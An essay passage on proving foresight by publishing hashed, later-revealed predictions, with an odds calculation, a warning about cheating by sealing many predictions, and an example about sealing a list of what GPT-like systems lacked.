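Publishing predictions without the explanation behind them gives away less. If a prediction would itself be a hint, its author can publish only its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the text but nobody can practically reverse. She adds random characters to the text before hashing it so that people can't test guesses against the hash. When she later reveals the full text, anyone can confirm that she wrote it before the event.

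Suppose someone with a correct mechanism gets 90 per cent of such predictions right, and someone with a wrong one gets 30 per cent. Each success triples the odds that the mechanism is correct, and each failure divides them by seven. If the predictions are independent, a claimant whose mechanism starts with a 17 per cent chance of being correct reaches 38 per cent after one success, 65 after two and 85 after three.

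A person could easily cheat, though, by sealing ten contradictory predictions and revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, she has to state publicly how many she has sealed and when she will open each one, or leave them with somebody who will open them on time.

If Yudkowsky had sealed a list in 2021 of what GPT-like systems lacked, he could now open the entries that developers have since worked out for themselves, showing how many of his ideas were right without telling developers anything new. The entries still sealed would be ideas that developers either hadn't found or had tried without success, and readers couldn't tell which. He could still seal whatever remains secret today, but it might take years to learn whether he was right, and alignment researchers would have nothing to work with until then.
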